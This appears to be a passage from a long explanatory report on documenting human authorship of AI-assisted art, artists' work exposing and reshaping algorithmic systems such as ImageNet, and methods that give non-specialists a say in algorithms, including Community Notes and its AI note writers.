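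Chinese courts have since demanded better proof. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because the designer could not reproduce them or show a process of creative adjustment. The same year, the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim to a picture of a cat pendant because the claimant had no original records and offered only a later re-enactment. Neither court ruled out prompting as authorship. Allen might have had a stronger case in Beijing than in Colorado with a complete log of his 624 attempts.

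### Keeping the evidence

Romano Law recommends keeping records of prompts, selections, edits and independent contributions. The questions the Office put to Allen suggest how to organise them.

1. Before using AI, save dated copies of the text, sketches and page plans.
2. For each generation, save the full prompt, any image supplied with it, the model's version and the settings. Include the seed, a number that starts the generation process, because the same prompt and seed can often produce nearly the same picture again.
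3. Keep rejected versions, with a short note of what was wrong and what changed next. They are evidence of choice but, as Allen found, may not establish authorship.
4. Export each generated picture before editing it, then save the edited file with its layers. Comparing the two shows exactly what the person added.
5. Write the disclosure from these records, and have somebody check it against the finished work.

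Suppose an author writes a picture book with 12 illustrations. One is drawn by hand, three are the author's ink drawings with colour added by AI, two are AI-generated pictures that the author has largely repainted, and six were generated from prompts alone.

| Part of the book | Best evidence | What to claim |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Dated drafts | All of it |
| One hand-drawn illustration | Sketches and a scan | All of it |
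| Three coloured drawings | Each drawing beside the AI's version | The drawing as it appears in the result |
| Two repainted pictures | The untouched output and the layered file | The repainting |
| Six pictures from prompts | Prompts, settings and rejected versions | No individual picture |
| Layout | Page plans, including abandoned ones | The selection and arrangement of text and pictures |

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires the author to use the Standard Application. The "Author Created" field could list the text, the hand-drawn illustration, the ink drawings, the repainting and the arrangement. The author could write "six illustrations and parts of five others, generated by artificial intelligence" under "Material Excluded", and should not name the AI or the company behind it as a co-author. Anyone who is unsure what to write can state that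 the work contains AI-generated material, and the Office will follow up.

If the author has already registered the book without disclosing the AI, they can correct the record with a supplementary registration. Otherwise the Office may cancel the registration, and a court may disregard it if the author knowingly gave inaccurate information that affected the Office's decision.

The author can also use these records to see where protection is weak. Another company could probably print one of the six prompted pictures on a mug, but it could not reprint the book. If the author hopes to sell toys of the bus driver, they would be wise to draw the driver by hand before giving the design to an AI.

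Doing this might have helped the owners of a more famous character, Tung Tung Sahur. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports on a legal fight over the cartoon figure, which resembles a stick and came from seven prompts. Two games companies began the case in November 2025 against an agency that represents the creators of such characters (Copyhype, 2026).

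### Control or visible labour

The Office says it looks for control and gives no credit for effort. Its treatment of Allen is consistent with this, since 114 hours of prompting did not make him the author of the generated image. Keirsey also made many choices for the cheese picture, but he had more control than Allen because he decided what went into each part of a single image. Allen could only accept or reject each picture as a whole, and the Office found no sign that his first 623 prompts had influenced how Midjourney handled the last.

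The standard works less well for newer tools. A direct test of control would be to change one instruction and see whether only that aspect of the picture changes. Getting the same result every time doesn't prove control, because the model may be producing its defaults. If an illustrator asks for a green coat and a lower street lamp, and the model makes exactly those changes, the illustrator has controlled both. Yet the Office said in its 2023 guidance that the AI still determines how to carry out follow-up instructions. Someone who directs fifty precise changes in words could therefore have a weaker claim to authorship than someone who makes five with a digital brush.

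The Office promises to judge each case on its facts, but it also argues that Allen's secret prompts could not have helped him, no matter how detailed, because Midjourney would still have filled in major elements. That is probably true of the 2022 version. If the Office applied the same reasoning to every later model, people who work by prompting would gain little from case-by-case review.

Authorship can also be hard to prove, because examiners often cannot tell from a finished picture how someone made it. An illustrator who paints digitally has a layered file that anyone can inspect, but one who gives a model written instructions may have only a chat log and a claim about what they intended. Illustrators who work with written instructions could strengthen their case by describing what each change should look like before they ask for it, then saving the results, including those the model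 got wrong.

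## Working with artists to interpret algorithmic systems

Some artists make work about AI systems as well as with them. A benefits office, museum or software company might commission such a work to explain a system to the public. Many claimants who wouldn't read a fairness assessment might try an exhibit that let them fill in an application and see how a model rated it.

A technical audit measures how a system behaves over many cases. For example, it could show that a face classifier misclassifies 12% of one group and 3% of another. An artwork rarely establishes such rates, because the artist chooses the examples. But it can show visitors a system's categories, the pictures someone filed under each one, and how the system labels their own faces. An auditor who checks how consistently a model applies the label "debtor" may never ask why anyone would try to recognise a debtor from a photograph.

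Artists can expose an existing system, build an alternative, stage an encounter between a system and the public, or advise while the design can still change.

### Exposing a system

ImageNet is a database of 14 million pictures that researchers use to train image-recognition models. Its creators took the categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that psychologists and linguists began in 1985. They collected pictures from search engines and paid online workers to check that each one matched its category. The full version had 2,832 categories of people, including slurs and labels like "philanthropist" that nobody can assign by sight.

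The artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford used ImageNet's people categories to train a model called ImageNet Roulette, which labelled any photograph a visitor uploaded. It spread widely online in September 2019, when their exhibition "Training Humans" opened in Milan. In *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, Barber (2019) reports being labelled a nobody and a psycholinguist. The model labelled other people as rape suspects or described them in outdated racial terms.

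That same week, the ImageNet team said it would remove 600,040 pictures of people. Crawford and Paglen said in a statement in The Art Newspaper (2019) that the work had "made its point" and applauded the team for taking a first step. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), the team's own account, dates the start of the clean-up to a year earlier, so the timing does not support crediting the artwork with the removal.

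| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2018 | The team begins its project on the people categories |
| January 2019 | It disables downloads of the full dataset |
| August 2019 | It submits a paper on the problem for peer review |
| September 2019 | ImageNet Roulette spreads, and the team publishes a summary of its work |
| 2021 | The team releases a version with 158 people categories |

The artwork may have prompted the team to publish its summary when it did, and it introduced the problem to many people who had never heard of ImageNet. Researchers did the clean-up. Yang and colleagues had 12 graduate students flag any category that could cause offence, and the students flagged 1,593. Online workers then rated how easy each remaining term was to picture, and the team kept only the highest-rated ones.

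The cleaned version has had little effect on the models people use. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, checked which version developers had used to train 65 publicly available models. Only one used the cleaned version. Many of the models were older than that version, but 19 of the 20 trained after its release did not use it either. Crawford helped make ImageNet Roulette and so has an interest in this question, but anyone can repeat the count. The cleaned version still contained 25,593 pictures from the earlier dataset's deleted categories, filed under other labels.

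### Building an alternative

Artists can also make their own datasets instead of criticising other people's. For *Myriad (Tulips)* (2018), Anna Ridler took thousands of photographs of tulips, labelled each one by hand and used them to train a model that generates images. She exhibits the photographs with their handwritten labels, so visitors can see how much work a dataset takes and that every label is somebody's decision. People might disagree, for example, about whether a half-open flower is a bud.

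*AI in the Public Eye* (Hemment, Currie and colleagues, 2023) reports that Ridler carefully balanced a dataset to avoid bias, but the model still generated unrepresentative pictures. This is one artist's observation, but an engineer could test it by counting. If half the training photographs show red flowers and only a fifth of the generated pictures do, the model has introduced an imbalance that the data did not have.

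In workshops for Caroline Sinders's *Feminist Data Set*, participants apply feminist writing to each step of making a chatbot, from collecting the data to designing the interface. This is slow, and it stops people from simply downloading a ready-made dataset. Hemment and colleagues think the method could help designers question their usual procedures, but they did not test this.

Both projects show that a dataset can be made differently, and roughly how long that would take. Neither could replace a dataset like ImageNet, which took 50,000 workers and 160 million candidate pictures to build.

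### Staging a public encounter

Jake Elwes's *The Zizi Show* is a cabaret of deepfakes (computer-generated videos of real people) made with 21 British drag performers. Elwes explains that software marks the position of a performer's skeleton, facial features and outline in each frame of a video. A neural network then learns to recreate the performer's image from these marks alone. After about three days of training, it can use the marks from someone else's movements to produce a video of the original performer moving the same way.

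Elwes created the character Zizi by training a network on all the performers together. The network could not distinguish between them, so it blended their bodies. The image sometimes breaks down as it shifts between performers, and visitors can see that the model is assembling a picture without identifying the people in it. Elwes wants to demystify the technology, and seeing these breakdowns probably helps visitors understand it better than reading a caption would.

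The clearest change is in how the project treats the people who supply its data. For an earlier work, Elwes added publicly available pictures of gender-fluid faces to an existing dataset. For *The Zizi Show*, the performers agreed to take part, and they are paid each time the work appears in public, according to the British Journal of Photography. The New Real, a research group at the University of Edinburgh, commissioned the first version. Its *The Zizi Show by Jake Elwes (2020)* reports that the performers, who then numbered 13, received credit and had a say in how their data was stored. The group also says the project taught a marginalised group about bias in machine learning and helped them contest it, but it offers no measurements of either.

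### Advising during design

Artists' advice is most useful before model training, because changing the data afterwards may mean starting again. Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst worked at this stage on *The Call*, shown at the Serpentine gallery in London in 2024. They were designing their own system rather than advising a company, but they also wanted to produce a method that others could adopt.

The artists wrote a songbook of hymns and singing exercises, then travelled with the gallery's technology team to record 15 choirs around Britain. They used the recordings to train AI models that sing. Serpentine's *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst* describes the singers as part of a "Data Trust experiment" that distributes power between people who contribute to the training data and people who use the models. In a data trust, somebody manages data on behalf of the people it came from. The Art Newspaper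 (2024) reports that the project was also exploring co-ownership.

The choirs knew what they were singing for, unlike people whose work developers collect from the internet without asking. Whether the singers gained any power depends on the terms. If 14 choirs want to license the model to an advertising agency and one objects, the trust needs a rule on whether the objecting choir can block the deal or only withdraw its own recordings. Withdrawal has little effect if the model has already learned from those recordings and nobody has to retrain it. Anyone copying the arrangement should settle these points before the first recording session.

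### What audiences learn

Hemment and colleagues asked how art might help the public understand AI. They held three online workshops in July and August 2020 with the artists Ridler, Sinders and Elwes, joined by engineers, social scientists and philosophers. The researchers then sorted the transcripts by theme.

The artists described displaying the training data, exposing the human labour behind it, adding data to reveal what was missing, and putting a system in an unfamiliar setting, as when Elwes projected computer-generated birds onto a natural landscape. All three also treat talks and discussions as part of the work. Ridler prefers to explain algorithms in writing and talks, leaving visitors something to work out in the gallery.

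The participants disagreed about what people should learn. One engineer wanted art to show what the technology does to people. A social scientist said art should raise questions about politics and economics, and that demystifying AI was not an artist's job. A philosopher warned that focusing on biased datasets can obscure larger problems, since a less biased facial recognition system could make it easier to over-police minorities.

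The paper concludes that art can reach people whom technical explanations do not. This is plausible, but the three artists were also co-authors, and nobody tested the claim with an audience. The workshops are good evidence of the artists' intentions but weak evidence of the art's effect on visitors.

*What's Behind the Magic?* (2025), a later experiment, did survey audiences, but about their impressions and not their knowledge. It studied a live dance performance with projected visuals, which AI produced in some showings. Among people who saw the AI version, those who knew beforehand how the visuals were made rated the visuals' artistic merit lower, and were more likely to say they looked random, than those who found out after the survey. Information about a system can therefore change how people see a work, but these ratings do not show whether anyone understood the system better.

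A museum could test what visitors learn by asking half of them a few factual questions on the way in and the other half the same questions on the way out. For ImageNet Roulette, one question might be whether most image-recognition software uses the artwork's labels for people. A visitor who wrongly answers yes may have learned something false from the exhibit. If correct answers rose from 40% to 55% with 100 people in each group, the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 29 points, so a small exhibition could detect only a large effect. The museum should also compare the artwork with a plain wall text, which is much cheaper, and question visitors again a month later.

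### How artists see their position

For *Navigating the automation of the arts* (2026), Frątczak, Ochu and colleagues interviewed ten artists, three curators and an organiser in Britain in 2022 and 2023. Most felt that the current direction of AI conflicted with their own values. They were tired of hype and objected to the emphasis on efficiency and profit. Several preferred small datasets they had collected themselves, partly to know what was in them.

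They also enjoyed the technology. An artist the researchers call Nathan could spend hours with Midjourney, but only by forgetting that it had implications for a career. Asked about the wider consequences, Nathan replied, "I feel uncertain. I feel anxious. I feel existential."

Frątczak and colleagues see artists like these as a counterweight to the technology industry. Most of the interviewees had public funding or paid for their own work, and some had other jobs, which left them freer to criticise. One curator hoped the industry would learn from artists who train models on people missing from ordinary datasets. The engineers in Edinburgh were less sure. One found art "self-contained" and could not see how it would affect her work, and another feared that artworks about bias often make only points that engineers already accept. The British researchers found their interviewees through AI arts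 programmes and their own contacts, so artists who refuse to use AI are probably underrepresented.

### When art misleads

A striking artwork can mislead people. As Barber reported at the time, ImageNet Roulette used labels that many image-recognition systems never learned, because the most widely used version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories and only three of them describe people: scuba diver, groom and baseball player. This defence of the systems later became weaker, because all 65 models that Luccioni and Crawford examined had been trained on larger versions. However, developers often replace the original labels when they adapt such a model. Visitors needed at least some of this context to understand the label they were given.

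Crawford and Paglen also face criticism over their use of JAFFE, a research dataset of photographs of female volunteers showing different facial expressions. Its co-creator Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, says the pair exhibited the pictures without permission and described the dataset so inaccurately that its makers hardly recognised it. An earlier commentary, *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), reports that visitors and professional photographers took pictures of the exhibits, and that a photograph clearly showing one volunteer's face went on sale at Getty Images. It took several days of emails and phone calls to have it removed.

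Lyons has a reputation to defend, and somebody independent needs to settle the historical dispute. The problem of consent is easier to judge. Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* examines how datasets treat the people in them, and an exhibition on that subject should not expose the same people to a larger audience. The artists could have blurred the faces or asked the volunteers for permission.

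Artists can also mislead by making a system seem more capable than it is. One engineer in the Edinburgh workshops objected that works about machines that dream make it harder to discuss the science sensibly.

### The Sora letter

A company that invites artists to use its system may gain more from their reputations than they do from the access. On 26 November 2024, a group of artists testing OpenAI's unreleased video generator, Sora, protested by letting the public use it. Elwes, Akten and colleagues, in *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, complained that about 300 artists were testing the software and giving feedback without pay, while a few would have their films shown through a competition. They accused OpenAI of "art washing", or using artists to make a product look good, and said nobody could share a video without the company's approval. They did not oppose AI in art, and recommended open-source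 tools.

*Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024) reports that people made 217 videos in the three hours before OpenAI closed access. According to *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024), a spokesperson said that taking part was voluntary and that artists had no obligation to give feedback or use the tool. The spokesperson also said that hundreds of artists had helped to prioritise new features and safeguards.

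The first reply is a reasonable answer to the charge of exploitation, since nobody had to work. The second strengthens the charge. If the artists influenced the features and safeguards, they were doing product development, which companies normally pay for. At 20 hours each and $50 an hour, 300 testers would have cost $300,000, a small sum for a company then worth about $150 billion. OpenAI's statement did not identify any feature that an artist had changed, so the public could not tell whether the programme was consultation or publicity.

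In Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), another tester defended the terms for testers. They had free use of an expensive tool, no duty to report bugs or promote the company, and a chance to become better known. The prizes of about $1,500 were low, but entering was optional. The tester also rejected the advice to use open-source tools, because many artists lack the hardware and skills to run them.

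The two accounts conflict on whether OpenAI had to approve each video. The letter says it did, while the Domus writer says testers could publish whatever they liked if they respected intellectual property. Publishing the agreement would have settled this, but not whether exposure is fair payment, which an established artist and a newcomer may judge differently.

### Terms for a commission

An organisation can avoid many of these problems by agreeing on terms with the artist before work begins. Suppose a benefits agency commissions an installation about a model that selects which requests for advance payments to review. Visitors fill in a request for an invented claimant, and some then have to wait and produce more evidence.

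| Term | What the contract should say |
|---|---|
| Access | The artist can run the model on invented cases, see which characteristics it uses and talk to the staff who review its results. |
| Independence | The agency can correct factual errors and remove personal data, but cannot approve the work, delay it or require praise. |
| Pay | The fee covers research and meetings as well as the finished piece. People who lend their faces, voices or stories are paid too, with a further payment for each new showing. |
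| Technical checking | An engineer from outside the agency checks every factual claim before the opening, and the artist marks what is invented. |
| Route to a decision | A named official receives the findings and replies in public by a fixed date. |

The agency may refuse access to the model because fraudsters could learn from it. The artist can then build a simulation, as long as a notice at the entrance says it is one. The contract should also let the artist keep copies of everything the system produces, since the system may be shut down. OpenAI closed the Sora app and website in April 2026, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

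Technical checking should not become a way to soften the work. If the engineer says the model does not use nationality, the artist must not claim that it does. But the artist can still show that non-UK nationals wait longer, if the agency's figures support it. If the artist and engineer cannot agree, they can print both views in the exhibition.

The last term is the easiest to leave out. The agency should choose a decision that is still open, such as whether to tell claimants that a model selected their request. Visitors could answer that question as they leave, after waiting in the invented claimant's place. They are not a fair sample of claimants, so their answers should not count as a vote, but they may give reasons the agency had not considered. The official could then have 60 days to change the letter to claimants or explain publicly why it will stay the same.

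## Giving non-specialists a say in how an algorithm decides

People without technical training can set an algorithm's rules, supply the judgements it learns from, audit its results or vote on its outputs. These methods give them more influence than just being asked for comments, since a benefits agency can invite exhibition visitors to comment on a letter and then leave it unchanged. How much power the methods give people depends on who can overrule them.

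| When people take part | Method | What they contribute | Who decides whether it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system runs | WeBuildAI, Collective Constitutional AI | Rules | The organisation that adopts the rules |
| During training | Jury learning | Judgements on examples | The operator, who chooses whose judgements to follow |
| After the system is in use | End-user audit | Evidence of errors | The company that receives the evidence |
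| Before each output appears | Community Notes | Ratings | A published formula |

All of these are collective methods, so none replaces the right of an affected person to have a human review their own case.

### Setting the rules

Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, drive donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Sending a donation to the nearest pantry saves the driver time, but one further away may need it more. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people involved in the service build an algorithm to choose the recipient. An earlier paper on the approach, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), reports hundreds of possible recipients and a few dozen voters, who were donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity's employees.

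Each participant builds a computer model of their own views. A volunteer's model might rank recipients higher when the drive is short. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three recipients, first place earns two points and second place earns one.

Suppose three models rank the pantries North, East, South, and two rank them East, South, North. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, East gets seven points, North six and South two. East wins because every model ranks it first or second, although a simple majority would have chosen North. The result therefore depends on the voting rule and on how many models each group may enter.

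According to *WeBuildAI*, the process made food distribution fairer, taught participants about algorithms and revealed inconsistencies in the charity's own decisions. But participants could only choose among the options they were given. A pantry manager, for example, can rank the recipients of a delivery but can't use the ranking to suggest that the charity buy a second van. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, which examines how algorithms assign pupils to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences in this way may even hold back social justice.

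Collective Constitutional AI asks people for principles instead of rankings. A *constitution*, in this sense, is a list of written principles that a developer uses to train a language model. Usually the developer writes it, but in an experiment by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, about 1,000 Americans helped. *C3AI* (2025) describes the steps:

1. Members of the public propose guidelines for how an AI should behave, and vote on them.
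2. The researchers select guidelines according to the votes.
3. They group the selected guidelines and rewrite them by hand as principles.
4. They train a model on the principles and test it.

Four researchers did the rewriting, which gave them a good deal of influence because popular guidelines can conflict. If people want an AI to be completely honest and also gentle with the bereaved, somebody has to decide which comes first. The public could check this work more easily if the researchers published each guideline beside the principle it became.

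According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the model trained on the public's principles performed as well as or better than the one trained on the developer's. That result doesn't show participants whether their own principle changed any answers. *C3AI* points out that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. How strong this objection is depends on how the researchers count the votes. If 900 people share one outlook and 100 share another, a simple count lets the larger group choose every principle, while a rule that requires support from both groups gives the smaller one some protection.

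### Supplying judgements

People often disagree about whether a comment is abusive. A developer who trains a classifier on the majority's label leaves out everyone else's judgement. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the developer choose openly whose judgement the classifier follows.

The method starts with examples that people from different groups have labelled. The developer decides how many seats each group gets on a jury. For each new comment, the system draws labellers at random to fill those seats and predicts how each would judge the comment. The system repeats the draw many times, averages the predictions within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

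Suppose 80% of the women and 30% of the men who labelled comments would call a certain remark abusive. A jury of six women and six men would cast an average of 6.6 of its 12 votes for "abusive", and the system would probably flag the remark. With two women and ten men, the average falls to 4.6.

This makes a hidden choice visible, but the developer still controls it and could try several juries and keep the most convenient one. The jurors' verdicts are also only predictions. The labellers they are based on may never learn which comments they "judged", and cannot object if the system gets their opinion wrong. A platform could reduce this problem by showing labellers some of the verdicts predicted for them and counting how many they accept.

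### Auditing the results

Users who audit a system know the situations in which it fails, so they may notice problems that experts miss, according to *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which describes designing audit tools with educators in Hawai'i. Lam and colleagues introduced *end-user audits* in 2022. *MonitrLLM* (2026) reports that they showed people without technical training can investigate a whole system if they have help forming a hypothesis, collecting evidence and communicating the result.

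Suppose a teacher in Hawai'i suspects that a school's chat filter treats Hawaiian Pidgin as rude, and so blocks harmless messages more often when they are in Pidgin. To test this, pupils write 50 harmless messages in Pidgin and 50 in standard English, and the filter blocks 14 of the first group and 4 of the second. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 5 to 35. The teacher can then send the supplier the figures and all 100 messages so that an engineer can repeat the test.

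The supplier can still ignore them. Some audits that users organised among themselves have led large technology companies to change or withdraw an algorithm, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). The teacher would have more power if the school's contract required the supplier to answer within 30 days.

### Community Notes and its formula

Community Notes puts ordinary users in the loop by giving them direct control over what an algorithmic process publishes. It began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, on the social network Twitter, now X. Contributors write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and others rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X says it shows a note publicly only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful.

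The main formula comes from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*. It treats a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A computer searches for the values that best match all the real ratings, without being told anyone's politics. It gives similar viewpoint numbers to people who tend to rate notes the same way, and in practice negative numbers correspond to the political left and positive ones to the right. If a rater's and a note's viewpoint numbers have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The note's helpfulness is the approval that the other terms don't account for.

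A note appears publicly only if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

Suppose 48 people rate two notes. Thirty-six have a viewpoint of +1 and 12 have a viewpoint of −1. Nobody is especially lenient or strict, and the overall mean is 0.2.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the 36 people at +1 | 36 | 27 |
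| Helpful ratings from the 12 people at −1 | 0 | 9 |
| Share of all ratings that are helpful | 75% | 75% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.50 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.55 |

For Note A, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 1 for the first group and 0.2 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0 for the second, which matches the ratings exactly. Much of Note A's support comes from people who share its viewpoint, so its helpfulness score is only 0.30 and it fails. Note B has as many helpful ratings, but they come equally from both sides, so it passes.

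An early version of Birdwatch showed any note that at least 84% of raters found helpful. Under that rule, Note A would be shown if 27 more people at +1 rated it helpful, because 63 of its 75 ratings would then be helpful. Under the newer formula, it still would not be shown, because its helpfulness would stay at 0.30.

These figures leave out a penalty that lowers every note's helpfulness score, especially if the note has few ratings. The formula also penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint, so support that can be explained by a shared viewpoint is counted as viewpoint rather than helpfulness. With both penalties, Note A scores about 0.25 and Note B about 0.44.

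Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the formula in a survey. People who saw notes it had selected were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. In a separate experiment on Twitter, notes made people 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts they appeared on.

### When AI writes the notes

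In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed that both people and AI systems write notes but only people rate them. X accepted the first AI note writer that September.

AI writers soon produced a large share of the notes that the public sees. Between September 2025 and March 2026, R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 24 active AI accounts, which wrote 13.9% of the notes shown. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes shown, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. In June, X's own AI writer alone wrote 52%, according to its developers (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*).

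Whether AI writes better notes than people depends on which notes are compared. The R Street Institute compared all the notes from each group. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same set of posts.

| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share shown, all notes (R Street Institute) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
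| Share shown, same set of posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Average helpfulness among people who rated every note on a post (Li and Bakker) | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The first row favors AI because AI writers work only on posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about anything. The second row puts AI at a disadvantage because Li and Bakker's writer had to wait for enough users to flag a post, so its notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes. The third row is the fairest comparison of the three, and it shows a small difference. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time.

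Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.1 higher than human-written notes on a scale from 0 to 1, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

Raters who criticised a note were more likely to call it unnecessary if AI had written it (37% against 26%), often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion. The raters were useful here because someone who understands the joke can reject a correction that is accurate but unnecessary.

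All these comparisons measure what raters liked, not whether the notes were accurate. A study cited by Miller and colleagues found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it predates the AI writers. An independent reviewer should check a random sample of the AI notes that passed, because a fluent note with a respectable source could be wrong and still please both sides.

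X has also tried a more collaborative arrangement, in which AI drafts a note and people suggest changes. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found that these notes improved with revision, but only 1.8% were shown, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. About three quarters of the posts they addressed had attracted no other kind of note, so they may have been harder cases. The collaborative notes also had a median of only five raters.

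People had less power in this arrangement because an AI system decided which suggestions to accept. It accepted 38% of criticisms of sources, but only 1.2% of suggestions that expressed a value judgement. This may produce better notes, but a contributor who thinks a note is unfair can do more by rating it than by explaining why.

### Waiting for raters

AI has made notes faster to write, but not clearly faster to approve. When X's AI writer and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, the AI was first 60% of the time. R Street Institute found that, among notes that reached a verdict, the median time to reach it was 6.0 hours for notes written by AI and 6.3 hours for notes written by people.

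Some notes take far longer, so the average delay is much higher than the median. Only 9% of notes appear at all, and those that do appear an average of 26 hours after the post, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). By then, most people who will see the post have already seen it.

The penalty on notes with few ratings explains part of the wait. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If k people have rated a note, then:

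helpfulness = average approval left over × k / (k + 9)

A note like B, with 0.55 left over and equal numbers of raters on each side, scores 0.31 with 12 ratings and needs 24 to reach 0.40. The penalty stops a few friends from pushing a note through, but it also holds back good notes that few people see. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every other check in a reconstruction of the main formula. About a third would have reached 0.40 with enough further ratings like those they already had, but 44% of the older notes in that third received no more ratings from established contributors after the first day.

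Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes that X has already shown. The measures include support and opposition on each side. In a replay of past data, this rule published about three quarters of the notes X had shown, a median of 0.9 hours sooner than X did, and 35,945 notes that X had not shown. The rule would do more to increase the number of notes than to shorten the delay.

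The other approach is to use raters' time better. X's AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June but took up only 22% of the ratings, partly because it withdraws notes that seem likely to fail. A model can delete a note after three ratings if it is confident enough that the note will fail. This saves effort, but nobody beyond those three raters gets to judge the note. X could estimate how many deleted notes would have passed by leaving a random sample of them in place.

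### Who takes part, and what they need to know

Community Notes raters are volunteers, not a representative sample of the public. The collaborative notes attract an even narrower group, 83% of whom had already earned the right to write notes. The 2022 version of the formula also removed people whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time. Together with other filters, this excluded roughly half of the raters. This filter keeps out careless and malicious people, but it can also exclude someone who is often right when the majority is wrong.

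Organised groups can influence the result too. Columbia Journalism Review describes how the owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to give an unhelpful rating to a note that X was already showing. The note lost its status about 24 hours later. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this, but the Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least 20 similar appeals.

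The concentration of writers creates another problem, because a formula that can block slanted notes cannot detect bias in which posts a writer chooses to correct. If an AI writer corrected false claims about vaccines but never false claims about nuclear power, each of its notes could still be fair and win support from both sides. Users' requests limit this risk by helping determine which posts the AI writers see. X could also publish which topics each prolific writer covers and which posts that writer declines.

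Participants need to know what their contribution will do, even if they don't know how to program. At the food charity, they need to see how a ranking changes where a delivery goes. People who draft principles need to see a model's answers with and without those principles. A Community Notes rater needs enough time to open the source and enough context to recognise a joke.

Even then, the formula can produce results that raters have no reason to expect. Laprevotte shows that a helpful rating can lower a note's score if the rater approves of almost everything, because the rating adds less support than the threshold requires. X should either explain this effect or change the formula.

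Raters' votes determine which notes appear, but X sets the rules, and raters don't vote on the 0.40 threshold or on whether AI may write notes. They may still have some influence on the rules. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) says public criticism of slow notes led X to announce a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025. Critics could make that case because X publishes its code and data.

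### Naming a decision that participants changed

In 2020 Sloane and colleagues warned of *participation-washing*, in which an organisation involves people to make a system look legitimate without giving them real influence, or takes their work without fair return. One test is to ask the organisation to name a decision that participants changed, and to say what it would otherwise have done, who asked for something different and where the change can be seen.

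Community Notes passes the test easily, because anyone can look up a note that raters approved or blocked. Collective Constitutional AI passes more narrowly. When Anthropic released its commercial Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on disability, to the many in the models' constitution.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool does badly at giving affected families a say. Since August 2016, it has scored families in the Pittsburgh area for the risk of child maltreatment when somebody calls the county's hotline. The county presented the tool's development as a model of responsible governance and said it had consulted external stakeholders. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined the official documents and found that the people consulted included caseworkers, agency leaders, foundations and a family court judge. Researchers had recorded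 the concerns of affected families, but no official document shows that the county received, considered or rejected them. Somebody may have discussed them informally, but the families have no way to find out.

The test can be unfair to an honest process in which participants agree with the original plan. In that case, the organisation should be able to show which alternatives were open and what result would have made it choose one. The test can also be too easy to pass, since an agency could let people change something trivial, such as the colour of a form, and count that as influence. Asking participants beforehand which decision matters most to them makes this harder to do.

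Passing the test doesn't settle whether the exchange is fair. R Street Institute estimates that volunteers spent 43,100 hours rating AI notes in seven months, worth about $646,500 at $15 an hour. X's developers also use past ratings to train their AI writer. The volunteers get a real say in return. Many may consider that enough, but X could ask them whether they do.

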